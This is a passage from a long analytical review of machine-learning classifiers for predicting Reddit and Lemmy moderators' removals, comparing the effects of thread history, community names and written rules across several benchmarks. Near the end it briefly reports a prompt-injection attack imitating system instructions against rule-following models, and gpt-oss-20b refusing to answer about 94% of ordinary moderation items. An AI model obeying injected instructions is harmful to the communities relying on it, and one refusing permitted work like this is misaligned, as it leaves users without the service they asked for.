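| Incivility | 80.6 | −0.2 | +2.4 |
| Format | 77.7 | −0.4 | +3.1 |

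The gain for off-topic comments makes sense, because judging whether a comment is off topic requires knowing the topic. Most of the gain (3.8 points) comes from adding the first earlier comment. The removed comment and its counterparts belong to the same post, so the model must be relating the comment to the conversation rather than learning that certain posts attract off-topic replies.

The results for trolling and meta-rules are less certain because the test set contains only about 80 removals for trolling and 60 under meta-rules, estimated from their shares of all removals. As the limit on earlier comments rises from zero to five, the prompt's score for trolling goes from 72.5 to 74.2, 72.8, 75.1, 74.2 and 77.5, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the limit chosen. The pattern is clearer for meta-rules, where the score rises five points with the first earlier comment and changes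 little afterwards.

The test set has about a thousand removals for incivility, so the result for that rule is much more precise. No amount of history improved the prompt's performance on it. He and colleagues conclude that the comment itself may contain enough information to detect incivility and hate speech. The recurrent model's hate speech results support this, but the prompt's performance on hate speech improved by 2.9 points with history.

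The two papers' results differ most clearly on format rules. History raised the macro F1 of Park and colleagues' format classifier by 8.5 points but slightly lowered CPL-NoViD's score. The different tasks can explain much of this. Park and colleagues' classifier had to distinguish format violations from spam, and the earlier messages helped it do so. CPL-NoViD's prompt already includes the cited rule, so the model doesn't need that help. The rest may be noise, because CPL-NoViD's format score was 2.1 points higher with four earlier comments (79.8) than with none, but fell to 77.3 with five.

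The results also differ for trolling and meta-rules. History tended to hurt Park and colleagues' models on these types but helped both of He and colleagues' designs. This supports Park and colleagues' suspicion about the additional weights, since He and colleagues' recurrent model also has such weights but learned them from all nine types at once and did not get worse on the rare ones.

### Two different F1 scales

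CPL-NoViD's score of 78.2 is not comparable with the 78.64 that Park and colleagues had reported three years earlier. When He and colleagues ran the older design themselves, with BERT and a recurrent network, it scored 76.5, so they call their 78.2 a new state of the art.

He and colleagues report that a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer, has an average F1 of 62.6, with 76.5 for incivility and 77.8 for spam. These scores cannot be macro F1, because a constant answer cannot score above 50 on that measure when there are two classes. The incivility score would fit an F1 calculated only on the comments left up if these were 62% of the total, and they are 61% of NormVio as a whole. But the baseline's scores for the rare types are too low to fit this explanation easily, and the paper does not give the formula.

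On Park and colleagues' scale, the best model scores about 30 points above a baseline that always gives the same answer. On He and colleagues' scale, it scores 16 points above that baseline, and only 4 points above it for incivility. Perspective scores 52.6 in He and colleagues' table, which is almost the same as the baseline implied by Park and colleagues' 50% claim but ten points below the baseline on He and colleagues' scale.

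With 50 training examples per rule type, CPL-NoViD scored 59.9, compared with 44.7 for the recurrent model. He and colleagues present this as evidence that prompts learn well from few examples, but both scores are below the baseline's 62.6. With 100 examples per type, the published scores of both models match those with the full training data to the last decimal for every rule type, which is almost certainly an error in the table.

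CPL-NoViD has an easier task than a moderator, who has to consider all the rules. Samory and colleagues point out that the published test only checks each comment against the rule already known to apply. When they tested the prompt without history against every rule of the comment's subreddit, its macro F1 was 51 for spam and 54 for format, where random guessing gives 49, but it was 85 for harassment. Being able to judge whether a comment breaks a given rule is therefore not enough to identify the rule that moderators would cite.

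### Accuracy in longer threads

He and colleagues also divided NormVio by thread length, counting the post and the target comment, and trained and tested a separate model for each length. They report micro F1 for these models because some rule types are too rare in the smaller sets.

| Comments in thread | Prompt | Recurrent model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.1 | 81.2 |
| 3 | 73.7 | 70.2 |
| 4 | 70.6 | 67.1 |
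| 5 | 65.8 | 63.8 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 67.1 |

Scores fall steadily as conversations lengthen to five comments, then recover at six, with CPL-NoViD's prompt recovering more strongly. He et al. infer that relevant context is harder to extract from longer conversations, and that CPL-NoViD makes better use of the context in the longest threads.

The decline may have simpler explanations. Longer threads contain less spam and more harassment and trolling, which Park and colleagues suspect users express less openly. Longer threads are probably also rarer, so the models would have had fewer of them to train on. The recovery at six comments may have a similar cause, if that group includes the longer threads that He and colleagues cut to six.

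The table shows that violations in longer threads are harder to detect. It does not show whether history helps more or less in those threads, because the experiment has no version without history at each thread length.

### The same question with GPT-5.2

*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests how much history helps a large language model not trained on moderators' decisions. The researchers again started from moderators' explanations on Reddit and used a language model to match them to rules. They checked 100 of the resulting labels by hand and found 96 correct. The benchmark contains 13,371 pairs of comments from 1,989 subreddits, each with one comment that broke a rule and one from the same post that drew no response from moderators. The researchers chose the second comment to share as many earlier comments as possible with the first, so finding the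 violation from the history alone is even harder than in NormVio.

The model sees the subreddit's description and all its rules, and has to pick the broken rule or "No rules broken". Always choosing the latter gives an accuracy of 50%. These are the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort as the researchers added more context:

| Input | Accuracy | Violations with correct rule | Acceptable comments passed |
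|---|---|---|---|
| Target comment | 55.0% | 40.9% | 69.2% |
| With earlier comments | 56.2% | 42.8% | 69.7% |
| With the post | 57.3% | 42.2% | 72.4% |
| With labels for users | 57.7% | 43.3% | 72.1% |
| With images | 57.6% | 42.6% | 72.7% |

Thread history, including the post, adds 2.3 points of accuracy. CPL-NoViD also gained 2.3 points, but on a different measure, so the match is a coincidence. Both results suggest a small average benefit. The earlier comments mainly helped GPT-5.2 find violations, while the post mainly helped it recognise acceptable comments. User labels such as "USER1" show who wrote each comment. A model needs them to detect someone answering their own question with a product link, but they added only 0.4 points across all comments.

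Smaller open models often did not benefit. Adding the post and earlier comments lowered the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 51.0% to 49.2%. Its "Thinking" variant, which reasons before it answers, improved from 40.3% to 47.2%, but always answering "No rules broken" would still have scored higher. Without this context, the variant flagged half of the acceptable comments, and adding it mostly made the variant flag fewer.

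As in NormVio, part of the difficulty is predicting which rule the moderators cite. In r/santamonica, one user wrote that another "must work for Dell" and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other redditors, but the moderators had cited a rule against calling people paid shills. The benchmark counts this as an error, although the model correctly recognised that the comment broke the rules.

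GPT-5.2 did worst on rules that depend on local standards. Even with the full context, its accuracy was 44% for rules about relevance and 43% for rules about low-effort comments, compared with 69% for civility. A model can see from the thread what the conversation is about, but not how far the moderators let people go off topic. History helped CPL-NoViD most on off-topic comments, but that model had been trained on thousands of moderators' decisions and was given the rule at issue.

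Moderators' past decisions can supply some of that information. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave two models, Jev and Laya, up to five similar comments from the same subreddit, along with the moderators' decisions on them. Both models take ordinary text as input but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. Across the study's benchmarks, the earlier decisions generally helped Jev select the exact rule, even when it already had the full list of rules. They often made Laya more or less likely to report a violation without making it better at telling violations from acceptable comments.

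## What a community's identity tells a classifier

Community identity improved the NormVio classifiers more reliably than thread history did. A community's name can indicate how often its moderators remove comments, what its members talk about, and which words its moderators tolerate. These three kinds of information need to be considered separately because a common way of building test sets completely hides how often each community's moderators remove comments.

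### Text evidence and base odds

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. By Bayes' rule, the odds that moderators remove a comment with text t in community c are

P(removed | t, c) / P(kept | t, c) = [P(t | removed, c) / P(t | kept, c)] × [P(removed | c) / P(kept | c)]

The first factor, the text evidence, is how many times more often the text occurs among the community's removed comments than among its kept ones. The second, the community's base odds, depends only on its removal rate.

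Suppose a remark's rudeness multiplies its odds of removal by 4 in each of two subreddits. In the first, moderators remove 2% of comments, so the odds rise from 2/98 to 0.082, or a chance of about 7.5%. In the second, they remove 20%, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 1, or a 50% chance.

A community's topic affects what words mean there. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022), in *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, give the example of a slur for transgender people that r/Honda users write as short for "transmission". Communities also differ in what they tolerate, so a comment can mean the same thing in two communities but be acceptable in only one. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet’s Hidden Rules*, studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 subreddits. Some groups of subreddits removed comments that only said thanks, and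 r/AskScience removed explanations of new discoveries that relied on high-school science.

*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan and Gilbert, 2019) reports that moderators removed comments supporting Donald Trump in some subreddits and comments opposing him in others. A classifier that sees only the text can learn that comments mentioning Trump are more likely to be removed, but not which side a particular subreddit removes.

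### How much removal rates vary

Moderators of r/france and r/italy removed 2% to 4% of comments on a typical day around Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but the rate in r/italy once rose above 10%, according to *A Longitudinal Study of Italian and French Reddit Conversations* (2024). Removal rates for posts can change more. *On TheoryOfReddit* reports that moderators of r/AmItheAsshole removed 14%, then 47%, then 78% of posts across three samples, the first from 2018. If a post's content is four times as likely to appear in removed posts as in kept ones, the increase from 14% to 78% would raise its chance of removal from 39% to 93%. A model that learned the old rate would badly underestimate that chance.

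A community's size is a poor guide to the share of its comments that are removed. *Bottom-up Systems at Scale* (Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) examined 107,006 subreddits and found that comments and removals both grow slightly faster than the number of active users, with exponents between 1.12 and 1.18. Even if the two exponents were at opposite ends of that range, the share of comments removed would be at most 1.5 times as large in a subreddit with a thousand times as many users. Subreddits of the same size differed widely.

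A community's removal rate depends on how much its moderators catch as well as how often its members break the rules, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that members behave well. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated that moderators of 97 popular subreddits removed only one in twenty comments that broke widely shared norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020.

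Some removals have nothing to do with the text. In *Who, Why, and How* (2026), the three most common reasons for removing posts were too little karma (the score users earn from others' votes), an unverified account and a new account. A classifier can learn from a subreddit's name that such removals are common there, but not which posts they will affect.

### What a balanced test set hides

Researchers often train and test on equal numbers of removed and kept comments. Park, Seering and Bernstein did this so their models would learn the features of a violation instead of the uneven class sizes, and they acknowledge that real comments are distributed differently. If each community's data are balanced, the base odds are 1 everywhere, so the second factor has no effect. The rude remark then has an 80% chance of being a removed comment in both subreddits.

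As with NormVio's matched comments, the test then gives little or no credit for the removal rate that a subreddit's name conveys. A model that has learned the real rates may even score worse, because it will estimate a 7.5% chance of removal for the remark in the first subreddit and pass it, while four out of five such remarks in the test were removed.

A community's base odds of removal multiply the odds for every comment in it by the same number, so they don't change the order of comments within the community. Knowing removal rates can therefore raise ROC AUC if researchers pool all comments before calculating it, but not, even on realistic data, if they calculate it for each community and then average the results.

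### Adding the name to ChatGPT's prompt

Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without information about the subreddit in *Decoding the Rule Book*. They combined removed comments from Chandrasekharan and colleagues' corpus with an equal number of kept ones, tested 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits, and averaged the scores across subreddits.

| Model | Knowledge of the subreddit | F1 | ROC AUC |
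|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 56 | 59 |
| ChatGPT | Name in the prompt | 70 | 72 |
| ChatGPT | Name and rules | 68 | 63 |
| BERT | None, one pooled model | 73 | 80 |
| BERT | One model per subreddit | 81 | 90 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | None | 17 | 42 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | Name in the prompt | 18 | 41 |

Only the first two ChatGPT rows isolate the effect of naming the subreddit. Both prompts ask whether moderators will delete a text, and they differ only in whether someone posts it "on Reddit" or in a named subreddit.

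ChatGPT may have gained much of its 14-point rise in F1 just by flagging more comments. F1 here probably covers only the removed comments, because LlamaGuard 2 scored 17, while giving every comment the same label would get a macro F1 of 33. On a balanced test, flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7 on the removed comments. ChatGPT scored below that without the community's name and three points above it with the name.

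The rise in ROC AUC from 59 to 72 is better evidence, because flagging more comments does not by itself change ROC AUC. Knowing removal rates can't change it either, since Kim and colleagues calculated the scores within each subreddit. ChatGPT must have used what it knew about a subreddit's topic or standards to rank that subreddit's comments better. With 9,700 test comments, the average score has a standard error of only about half a point.

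The version with rules also changes the question in the prompt, from whether moderators will delete the text to whether the rules prohibit it, so the lower scores do not isolate the effect of the rules.

Adding the community's name did not improve detection by LlamaGuard 2, a model that screens chatbot inputs and outputs. A name probably helps only if the model has learned something about the community and can apply it to the task.

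The BERT rows compare two ways of training, neither of which gave the model the subreddit's name. The pooled model learned from 60 subreddits, although the test covered 97. Each separate model learned from its own subreddit's moderation decisions, with a median of about 18,000 training comments. The gap of eight points in F1 and ten in ROC AUC therefore reflects the value of a community's own moderation history. To isolate the effect of the name, Kim and colleagues would have had to give it to the pooled model.

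### The same words in different subreddits

Kim and colleagues also examined which words their models associated with removal. They trained a variant of BERT that splits each comment into two parts, scores each part separately and adds the scores, so the trained model can also score a short phrase alone. The table shows the probability of removal for each phrase, in percent, along with the average over all subreddits.

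| Term | r/politics | r/Games | r/history | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Russian" | 96 | 73 | 69 | 56 |
| "Trump" | 58 | 100 | 93 | 79 |
| "Tesla" | 36 | 84 | 82 | 49 |
| "holy shit" | 51 | 78 | 84 | 50 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the high score of "Russian" in r/politics to users calling each other Russian spies. Trump, by contrast, was an ordinary subject there but an unwelcome one in r/Games.

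Because the training data are balanced, a score of s corresponds to a likelihood ratio of s/(1 − s). For "Russian", this ratio is 24 in r/politics and 2.7 in r/Games. If moderators in both communities removed 5% of comments, which Kim and colleagues cite as typical of Reddit, the word alone would imply a 56% chance of removal in r/politics and 12% in r/Games.

In r/fantasyfootball, where users discuss which American football players to pick for imaginary teams, "thinking about starting" and "should I use" predicted removal. The subreddit bans separate threads about a user's own team. The phrases are harmless and perhaps welcome in the right thread, but the data do not record which thread a comment came from. With the subreddit's name in its prompt, ChatGPT had an F1 score of only 32, while BERT trained on the subreddit scored 82. In r/Games, the scores were 57 and 85. Game titles and company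 names there often appeared in removed comments that criticized the companies, and place names such as "Utah" probably marked comments as off-topic.

Tolerance of personal remarks varied too. Direct insults to someone's intelligence averaged a score of 84, compared with 57 for phrases such as "get your" and "keep your". One of the six subreddits Kim and colleagues plotted scored much lower on these phrases. They suspect it is an advice community, where telling people what to do is normal, but they withheld the subreddits' names, so readers cannot check.

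Scores from balanced data, where half the comments are removals, are easy to misread. In 16% of subreddits, more than 90% of the comments containing "mod" were removals, and Kim and colleagues infer that many communities may tolerate no discussion of moderators. But a 90% share in balanced data means that the word is nine times as common in removed comments as in the others. If a subreddit removes 5% of all comments, one containing "mod" has a 32% chance of removal, which is high but leaves most such comments online.

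Criticism of moderators makes up little of what they remove. In a sample of 263,657 removed posts and comments, *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) found that the average community removed 102 that did not mention moderators for each one that did. Few comments mention moderators in the first place, so those that do could still be removed at a higher rate. A classifier may still wrongly flag comments for mentioning moderators. Of Kim and colleagues' 60 subreddit models, 16 flagged all 50 invented comments that mentioned a "mod" without any criticism.

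### Removed and kept comments from different months

Kim and colleagues' removed comments date from May 2016 to March 2017, but their kept comments come only from October and November 2016. A model can exploit this difference by learning which words were in the news outside those two months. "Russian", for example, may be more common among the removed comments because of their dates. US intelligence agencies published their report on Russian interference in the presidential election in January 2017, after the kept comments end.

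The r/fantasyfootball result is less likely to be an artifact of when the comments were posted. The kept comments all come from the middle of the football season, when users decide every week whom to start, while the removed comments also cover the off-season. This difference should make "thinking about starting" more common in kept comments, but the model associated the phrase with removal.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues measured a similar problem in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), which reports on removals from the same corpus in nine subreddits, including r/funny and r/nosleep. Their first set of kept texts covered at most six days per subreddit, while the removals covered eleven months. A simple classifier using only short character sequences relied partly on names of news events from the collection period.

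They then sampled new kept texts evenly across the eleven months. The character-based classifier's ROC AUC fell from 80.6 to 76.0 on five subreddits for humour and similar content, and from 83.4 to 80.8 on four about books, stories and television. Their full language model lost two to three points. They also deleted bot messages and moderation notices when they rebuilt the dataset, so the change in dates may not explain the whole drop. A drop of two to three points is still as large as many of the gains from context described above.

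The kept comments in Kim and colleagues' data cover two months rather than a few days, so the problem may be smaller there. It affects BERT, which was trained on these data. It may affect the separate models most, since a model for r/Games can learn which games were new in which month. It cannot explain ChatGPT's gain from the community's name, because ChatGPT was not trained on the two sets of comments.

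Dates also do not explain every advantage of local training. On the rebuilt data, Spangher and colleagues fitted a model that scores texts against written criteria. It came closer to the full language model when they fitted it to one subreddit than when they pooled subreddits with different norms.

### Reclaimed slurs

Kurrek and colleagues tested whether a subreddit's name helps a classifier judge slurs, where a community's tolerance and a word's meaning matter most. Their 39,811 Reddit comments all contain a slur, and human annotators had judged how the writer used it. About half the uses are derogatory. In the rest, the writer discusses or quotes the slur, uses a word that only looks like it, or belongs to the targeted group and has reclaimed it. They trained BERT to separate derogatory uses from all others, with and without the subreddit's name after the comment.

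| Use of the slur | Comments | Flagged without name | Flagged with name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | 20,531 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed | 16,729 | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Different meaning | 1,998 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| Reclaimed | 553 | 47.2% | 39.6% |

Giving BERT the community's name reduced false alarms without reducing the share of derogatory comments it caught. The gain was largest for reclaimed slurs, as when a transgender user applied one to herself and added that "some of us are actually really cool". But the gain amounts to 42 fewer false alarms among 553 comments, and BERT still flagged two in five of them.

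Including the community's name corrected 1,364 of BERT's decisions but introduced 1,067 new errors, so accuracy rose only from 88.6% to 89.3%. It removed 765 false alarms and created 480 new ones.

The data did not balance derogatory and other uses within each subreddit, so the subreddit's name could help a classifier by indicating how often uses there are derogatory. A logistic regression can test this because it gives each name a single weight, which multiplies the odds by the same amount for every comment from that subreddit. Adding the name left the regression's accuracy at 80.0%. BERT can also relate the name to particular words, and it did improve, which suggests that it learned more than a rate for each subreddit. The test is imperfect because the regression's training penalises large weights and may have kept the names' weights too small.

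Kurrek and colleagues also examined whether supportive and hostile communities form groups. They represented about 10,400 subreddits as vectors, based on how many active users each pair had in common. The nearest neighbours of r/gaybros, a community for gay men, were r/askgaybros, r/gay and r/gaymers. Racist and misogynistic subreddits were also close to others of their kind.

Also giving BERT the names of the five nearest subreddits did not help, and accuracy was 89.2%. Kurrek and colleagues suspect this is because small communities, which should benefit most, contributed few comments. Shared users may also be an unreliable guide to moderation, since Van Koevering and colleagues found that communities with many users in common tend to diverge in their rules.

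### Recognising what a community values

Removals show only what moderators reject. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise what a community likes. The dataset has 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half with vote scores in their community's top 5% and half from below the 70th percentile, and excludes removed comments. A detector that treated the least toxic comments as the most valued had a ROC AUC of 45, slightly below the 50 expected from guessing, so community approval is not simply the opposite of toxicity.

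The next table shows ROC AUC as the researchers added context. They only prompted the three GPT models, but fine-tuned Gemma and Qwen, two small open models, on the task.

| Model | Comment alone | With subreddit's name and description | With parent comment too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 61 | 62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56 | 57 | 59 |
| GPT-5 mini | 53 | 54 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65 | 66 | 71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 64 | 65 | 70 |

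The name and description added one to three points, far less than the 13 points the name added for ChatGPT in Kim and colleagues' test. The parent comment helped the two trained models more. The first column may not be a true baseline, because Goyal and colleagues describe their basic prompt as including the subreddit's description, yet its scores are identical to those labelled comment-only.

They also report that GPT models with simple prompts missed more than 80% of valued comments, which they attribute to a generic idea of quality that undervalues jokes and casual swearing. The base-rate formula suggests another cause. The models were asked whether a comment was in the top 5%, but half of the test comments were. A model that uses 5% as the base rate starts from odds of 1 to 19 and should label a comment valued only if the evidence in the text favors that label by more than 19 to 1, so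 it will miss many valued comments even if it judges the text well.

Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's errors and found that the model rejected inside jokes in gaming communities as irrelevant and overrated confident but wrong answers in r/AskHistorians. But these errors came from the comment-only condition, so they do not show how well the model applies local standards when it knows the community.

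ModernBERT, a newer encoder, did best after training, with a ROC AUC of 74 when a separate model was trained for each community and 73 when one model was trained on pooled data. Each separate model needed 4,000 training comments, compared with 60,000 for the pooled model. *The Language of Approval* (2025) found that separate models did better in communities whose posts differ in meaning from Reddit's average, while the pooled model did better in more typical communities, such as those built around memes.

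These language models date from 2025 or earlier, and all the comments are from 2016 and 2017, so the scores and the communities' tastes may be different today.

### Judging a comment by where someone posted it

If a classifier uses the community's name, two people can write the same words and get different verdicts. Someone who reclaims a slur in a hostile subreddit may be flagged because other people there use it as an insult, which seems unfair.

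Moderators also deliberately judge comments by where they appear. A joke that r/AskHistorians removes may be welcome in a gaming community, and new users can learn what each community expects. A classifier that ignored these differences would apply one standard everywhere, usually that of the people who labelled its training data.

This defence covers topic and tolerance, which affect what a comment means or does in a particular place, but it does not cover base odds. A moderator has no reason to remove a remark because other members' comments were removed last month. Yet in the example above, the writer in the stricter subreddit faces almost seven times the risk for text with the same evidence against it. The difference may come from more active moderators rather than worse behaviour. If the classifier's flags lead to more removals, and the next version trains on those removals, the gap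 can widen without any change in what people write.

When moderators review their subreddit's comments from the highest score down, the subreddit's overall removal rate does not affect the order. But when a platform applies one threshold to all its communities, that rate can affect whether a comment is flagged.

One remedy is to balance removed and kept comments within each community's training data, so that the model learns from the text and not from the community's removal rate. Each community would then set its own threshold. The scores would be too high as probabilities (80% instead of 7.5% for the remark in the first subreddit), but moderators could still use them to decide which comments to read first.

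## Giving the model the community's written rules

A community's name helps a classifier only if the model has already learned something about that community. Including the rule text in the input supplies part of this knowledge. It also means the classifier doesn't need a fixed set of labels. Each NormVio classifier detects one of nine types of violation, so "Be kind to beginners", from the baking example, would count as a civility rule like any other. A model that receives the rule's wording can take into account that it concerns beginners, and moderators can change the rule without retraining the model.

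Some models receive the comment with one rule at a time and estimate how likely the comment is to break it. Others receive the full list and pick one rule, or none. Scoring one rule at a time lets false alarms add up. If a model wrongly flags 3% of acceptable comments under each rule and its errors are independent, then in a community with eight rules it will flag 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, of acceptable comments at least once. Errors under similar rules tend to coincide, so the real share would be lower, but a test that pairs each comment with only one rule can't measure this buildup at all.

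### NormVio with the rule's wording

Park and colleagues trained a model of this kind alongside their nine classifiers. Its input is the comment, a separator token and the exact wording of one rule. Because the rule specifies what to look for, a single model can learn from all types of violation. One version received only the comment and the rule, another also received the thread history, and the fullest received the subreddit's name as well.

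The positive training examples pair each removed comment with the rule its moderator cited. Some negative examples pair a comment that moderators left up with the rule its removed counterpart broke. Others pair a removed comment with another rule chosen at random from the same subreddit, for example an advertisement for a referral code with "No Politics". Without these mismatched pairs, the model could learn to recognise removed comments and ignore the rule. But some of the mismatched pairs are labelled wrongly, because a comment can also break a rule that its moderator didn't cite.

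When the input included the rule text, adding conversation history and the subreddit's name helped little. Park and colleagues suggest that the rule's wording is enough to resolve some ambiguous comments. Their harassment results offer a more specific explanation. In those results, the subreddit's name mostly helped the classifier guess which type of rule moderators would cite, and a model that judges a comment against the rule's text doesn't need to guess that.

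The scores do not show whether the new model, which is given the rule text, outperforms the nine classifiers, because the tests differ. Park and colleagues tested the new model by pairing each comment with every rule of its community. NormVio's communities have 7.7 rules on average, so only about one pair in twenty was a violation.

### How ModQ picks a rule

Samory and colleagues treat the choice of rule as a question-answering task. In their system, ModQ, the comment is the question and the community's rules are the text that contains the answer. Both variants of ModQ start from the same type of BERT model as Park and colleagues' classifiers, so a larger encoder cannot explain any advantage ModQ has over them.

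ModQ-Extract receives all the rules as one numbered text. For r/HomeBaking, this might be "1. Be kind to beginners. 2. No links to shops. 3. Include your recipe." The model predicts where the answer starts and ends in this text. If it selects "kind to beginners", the answer is rule 1. If the selection includes parts of several rules, the system chooses the one with the largest share of its text selected.

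Such a model could learn that moderators of a certain subreddit usually cite rule 1 and stop using the wording. Samory and colleagues therefore altered the rule lists during training:

- They shuffled the rules, so that a rule's position revealed nothing.
- They renumbered them at random, so that the number revealed nothing either.
- They deleted one random rule, so that the model could not rely on a memorised list. Sometimes this was the rule the comment had broken, which left the model with a list that did not contain the right answer.

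ModQ-Select is a multiple-choice model that scores the comment against each rule separately and returns the rule with the highest score. The order of the rules cannot affect the result because each rule is in a separate input. Since the model returns only one rule, a long list does not cause it to flag a comment under several rules, as a system that flags every rule above a threshold could. The input also includes the community's name, so the results do not isolate the effect of the rule text.

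### Moderation logs from Lemmy

NormVio contains only rules that a moderator cited in public. To train and test ModQ with complete rule lists, Samory and colleagues collected a second dataset from Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit. Lemmy publishes its moderation logs, including removed comments and the moderators' reasons. The dataset has 40,534 comments from 413 communities. Moderators removed 19,016 of them and left up the other 21,518.

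Lemmy communities usually put their rules in their descriptions, and the logs preserve the description from the time of each removal, so the researchers could use the rules in force that day. They had GPT-4o extract the rules from the descriptions and found it 87% accurate in a check of 100 rule sets. In 80% of removals, the moderator cited a rule by number. For the rest, the researchers matched the moderator's explanation to the rule with the most similar wording. They left out mass removals and comments that moderators later restored, which makes the labels cleaner than those in a raw log.

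### ModQ against NormVio and CPL-NoViD

The table compares ModQ with Park and colleagues' nine classifiers, which received the comment and the community's name, and with He and colleagues' CPL-NoViD. Naive Bayes is a simple method based on word frequencies, trained separately for each community. The rule-type scores are macro F1, averaged here over the ten types that Samory and colleagues report. The other columns show macro F1 for predicting whether moderators removed the comment at all.

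| Model | Reddit, rule types | Reddit, removed or not | Lemmy, rule types | Lemmy, removed or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 48 | 28 | 80 | 76 |
| Nine NormVio classifiers | 77 | 85 | 86 | 84 |
| CPL-NoViD, without thread history | 73 | 53 | 83 | 80 |
| ModQ-Extract | 82 | 83 | 85 | 85 |
| ModQ-Select | 82 | 86 | 87 | 87 |

On Reddit, ModQ beats the NormVio classifiers by five points at identifying the type of rule. ModQ-Select is only one point better than those classifiers at predicting whether moderators removed the comment, and ModQ-Extract is two points worse. The rule text therefore mainly helps the model identify the type of rule, as the subreddit's name did in Park and colleagues' experiments.

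Rule text can be expected to improve predictions of removal only slightly, because within one community it is the same for every comment until the moderators edit it. A model that knows the community's name and has seen enough of its removals could in principle predict them equally well without the rules. In the notation used earlier, I(Y; rules | comment, name) is zero as long as the rules do not change. Rule text can still help when a model has seen few of a community's removals, as with most subreddits in NormVio.

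CPL-NoViD's low scores on Reddit are more likely due to how it was trained than to missing conversation history. In Samory and colleagues' test, it had to judge each comment against every rule, but in training it had never seen a removed comment paired with the wrong rule. Samory and colleagues also left out the earlier comments that He and colleagues designed it to use, but these had added only 2.3 points in He and colleagues' own test.

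Choosing the right rule on Reddit was also easier than it would be for a moderator. Samory and colleagues could not retrieve the subreddits' full rule lists, so they rebuilt the lists from the rules cited in NormVio. Each comment came with an average of three rules, less than half the number the communities actually have.

The Lemmy test has full rule lists, but a Naive Bayes classifier using only word frequencies averages 80 there, compared with 48 on Reddit. This may be partly because it had about four times as many comments per community to learn from on Lemmy. Another possible reason is that the comments left up are sampled at random from the same community instead of the same post, so differences in topic can reveal which comments moderators removed. The rule types also overlap heavily. About 80% of Lemmy removals fall under a rule whose types include meta-rule, so a model can score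 well on that type by recognising removals in general. ModQ-Select's one-point lead over the NormVio classifiers on Lemmy is therefore weak evidence that rule text helps.

ModQ-Select's most common mistake was to let through comments that moderators had removed, especially under rules about civality, content, format or meta-rules. When it chose the wrong rule, that rule was often related to the correct one, such as a content rule in place of a format rule. Samory and colleagues recommend it as an aid to moderators for this reason. All models did worse on communities and rules that the researchers had kept out of training.

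### Rules in a language model's prompt

A large language model can receive the rules in its prompt without training on moderators' decisions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach "policy-as-prompt". It is attractive because editing a written rule is easier than retraining a model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes a developer's written policy and returns a decision with an explanation.

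Neumann and colleagues argue, without running an experiment, that such a prompt cannot guarantee how the model will behave. The company that built the model has usually given it other instructions, which take priority over the moderators' rules and may conflict with them. Users can also write comments designed to manipulate the model. Even a reliable system might harm a community, because moderators who no longer apply the rules lose practice in interpreting them, and may reword rules to suit the model instead of their members. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should assist moderators, not replace their deliberation.

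In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow rules that change with the setting. They judged the same 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, for a news livestream, an esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. Each rule forbids a combination of an action and a target, such as hate towards a religion, and anything a set doesn't forbid is allowed. For example, the shopping rules forbid all insults, while the esports rules forbid only insults about gender.

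They evaluated more than 20 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Among the six they examined more closely, F1 averaged over the four settings ranged from 54 for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 61 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the six models' average from 58 to 61, with the largest gain under the coding forum's rules. Longer reasoning raised DeepSeek-v3.1's score from 60 to 65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 57 to 55.

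Dong and colleagues infer that models fall back on how toxic a text sounds when the rules permit insults. Their main example is GPT-4.1's precision, which was 72% under the shopping rules and 51% under the esports rules. But the esports rules forbid much less, so fewer texts break them. Precision falls when violations are rarer, even if a model judges equally well. If 40% of the texts break the shopping rules and 20% break the esports rules, which fits the published counts of violation types, a model with 72% precision under the shopping rules and unchanged error rates would have 49% under the esports rules, close to GPT-4.1's 51%. The models may still ignore permissions, but showing this would require comparing how often they flag texts that contain only permitted insults.

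The labels are another weakness. DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o labelled the texts, and people decided only when all three disagreed. The same models were among those tested, so the scores partly measure agreement with the three models' labels.

GMP also provides some evidence on Neumann and colleagues' concerns. An attack that imitated system instructions only lowered DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 under the changing rules from 60 to 58, so manipulation was not the main source of error, at least for this model and attack. Conflicting instructions were a bigger problem for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which gave no usable answer for about 94% of the texts under three of the rule sets. Dong and colleagues attribute this to its safety training and excluded the model from the comparison.

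None of these scores shows how much the rules add, because no model was tested without them. In Kim and colleagues' test, ChatGPT scored lower when given the subreddit's rules than when given only its name, but the question in the prompt also differed.

### Writing rules from similar cases

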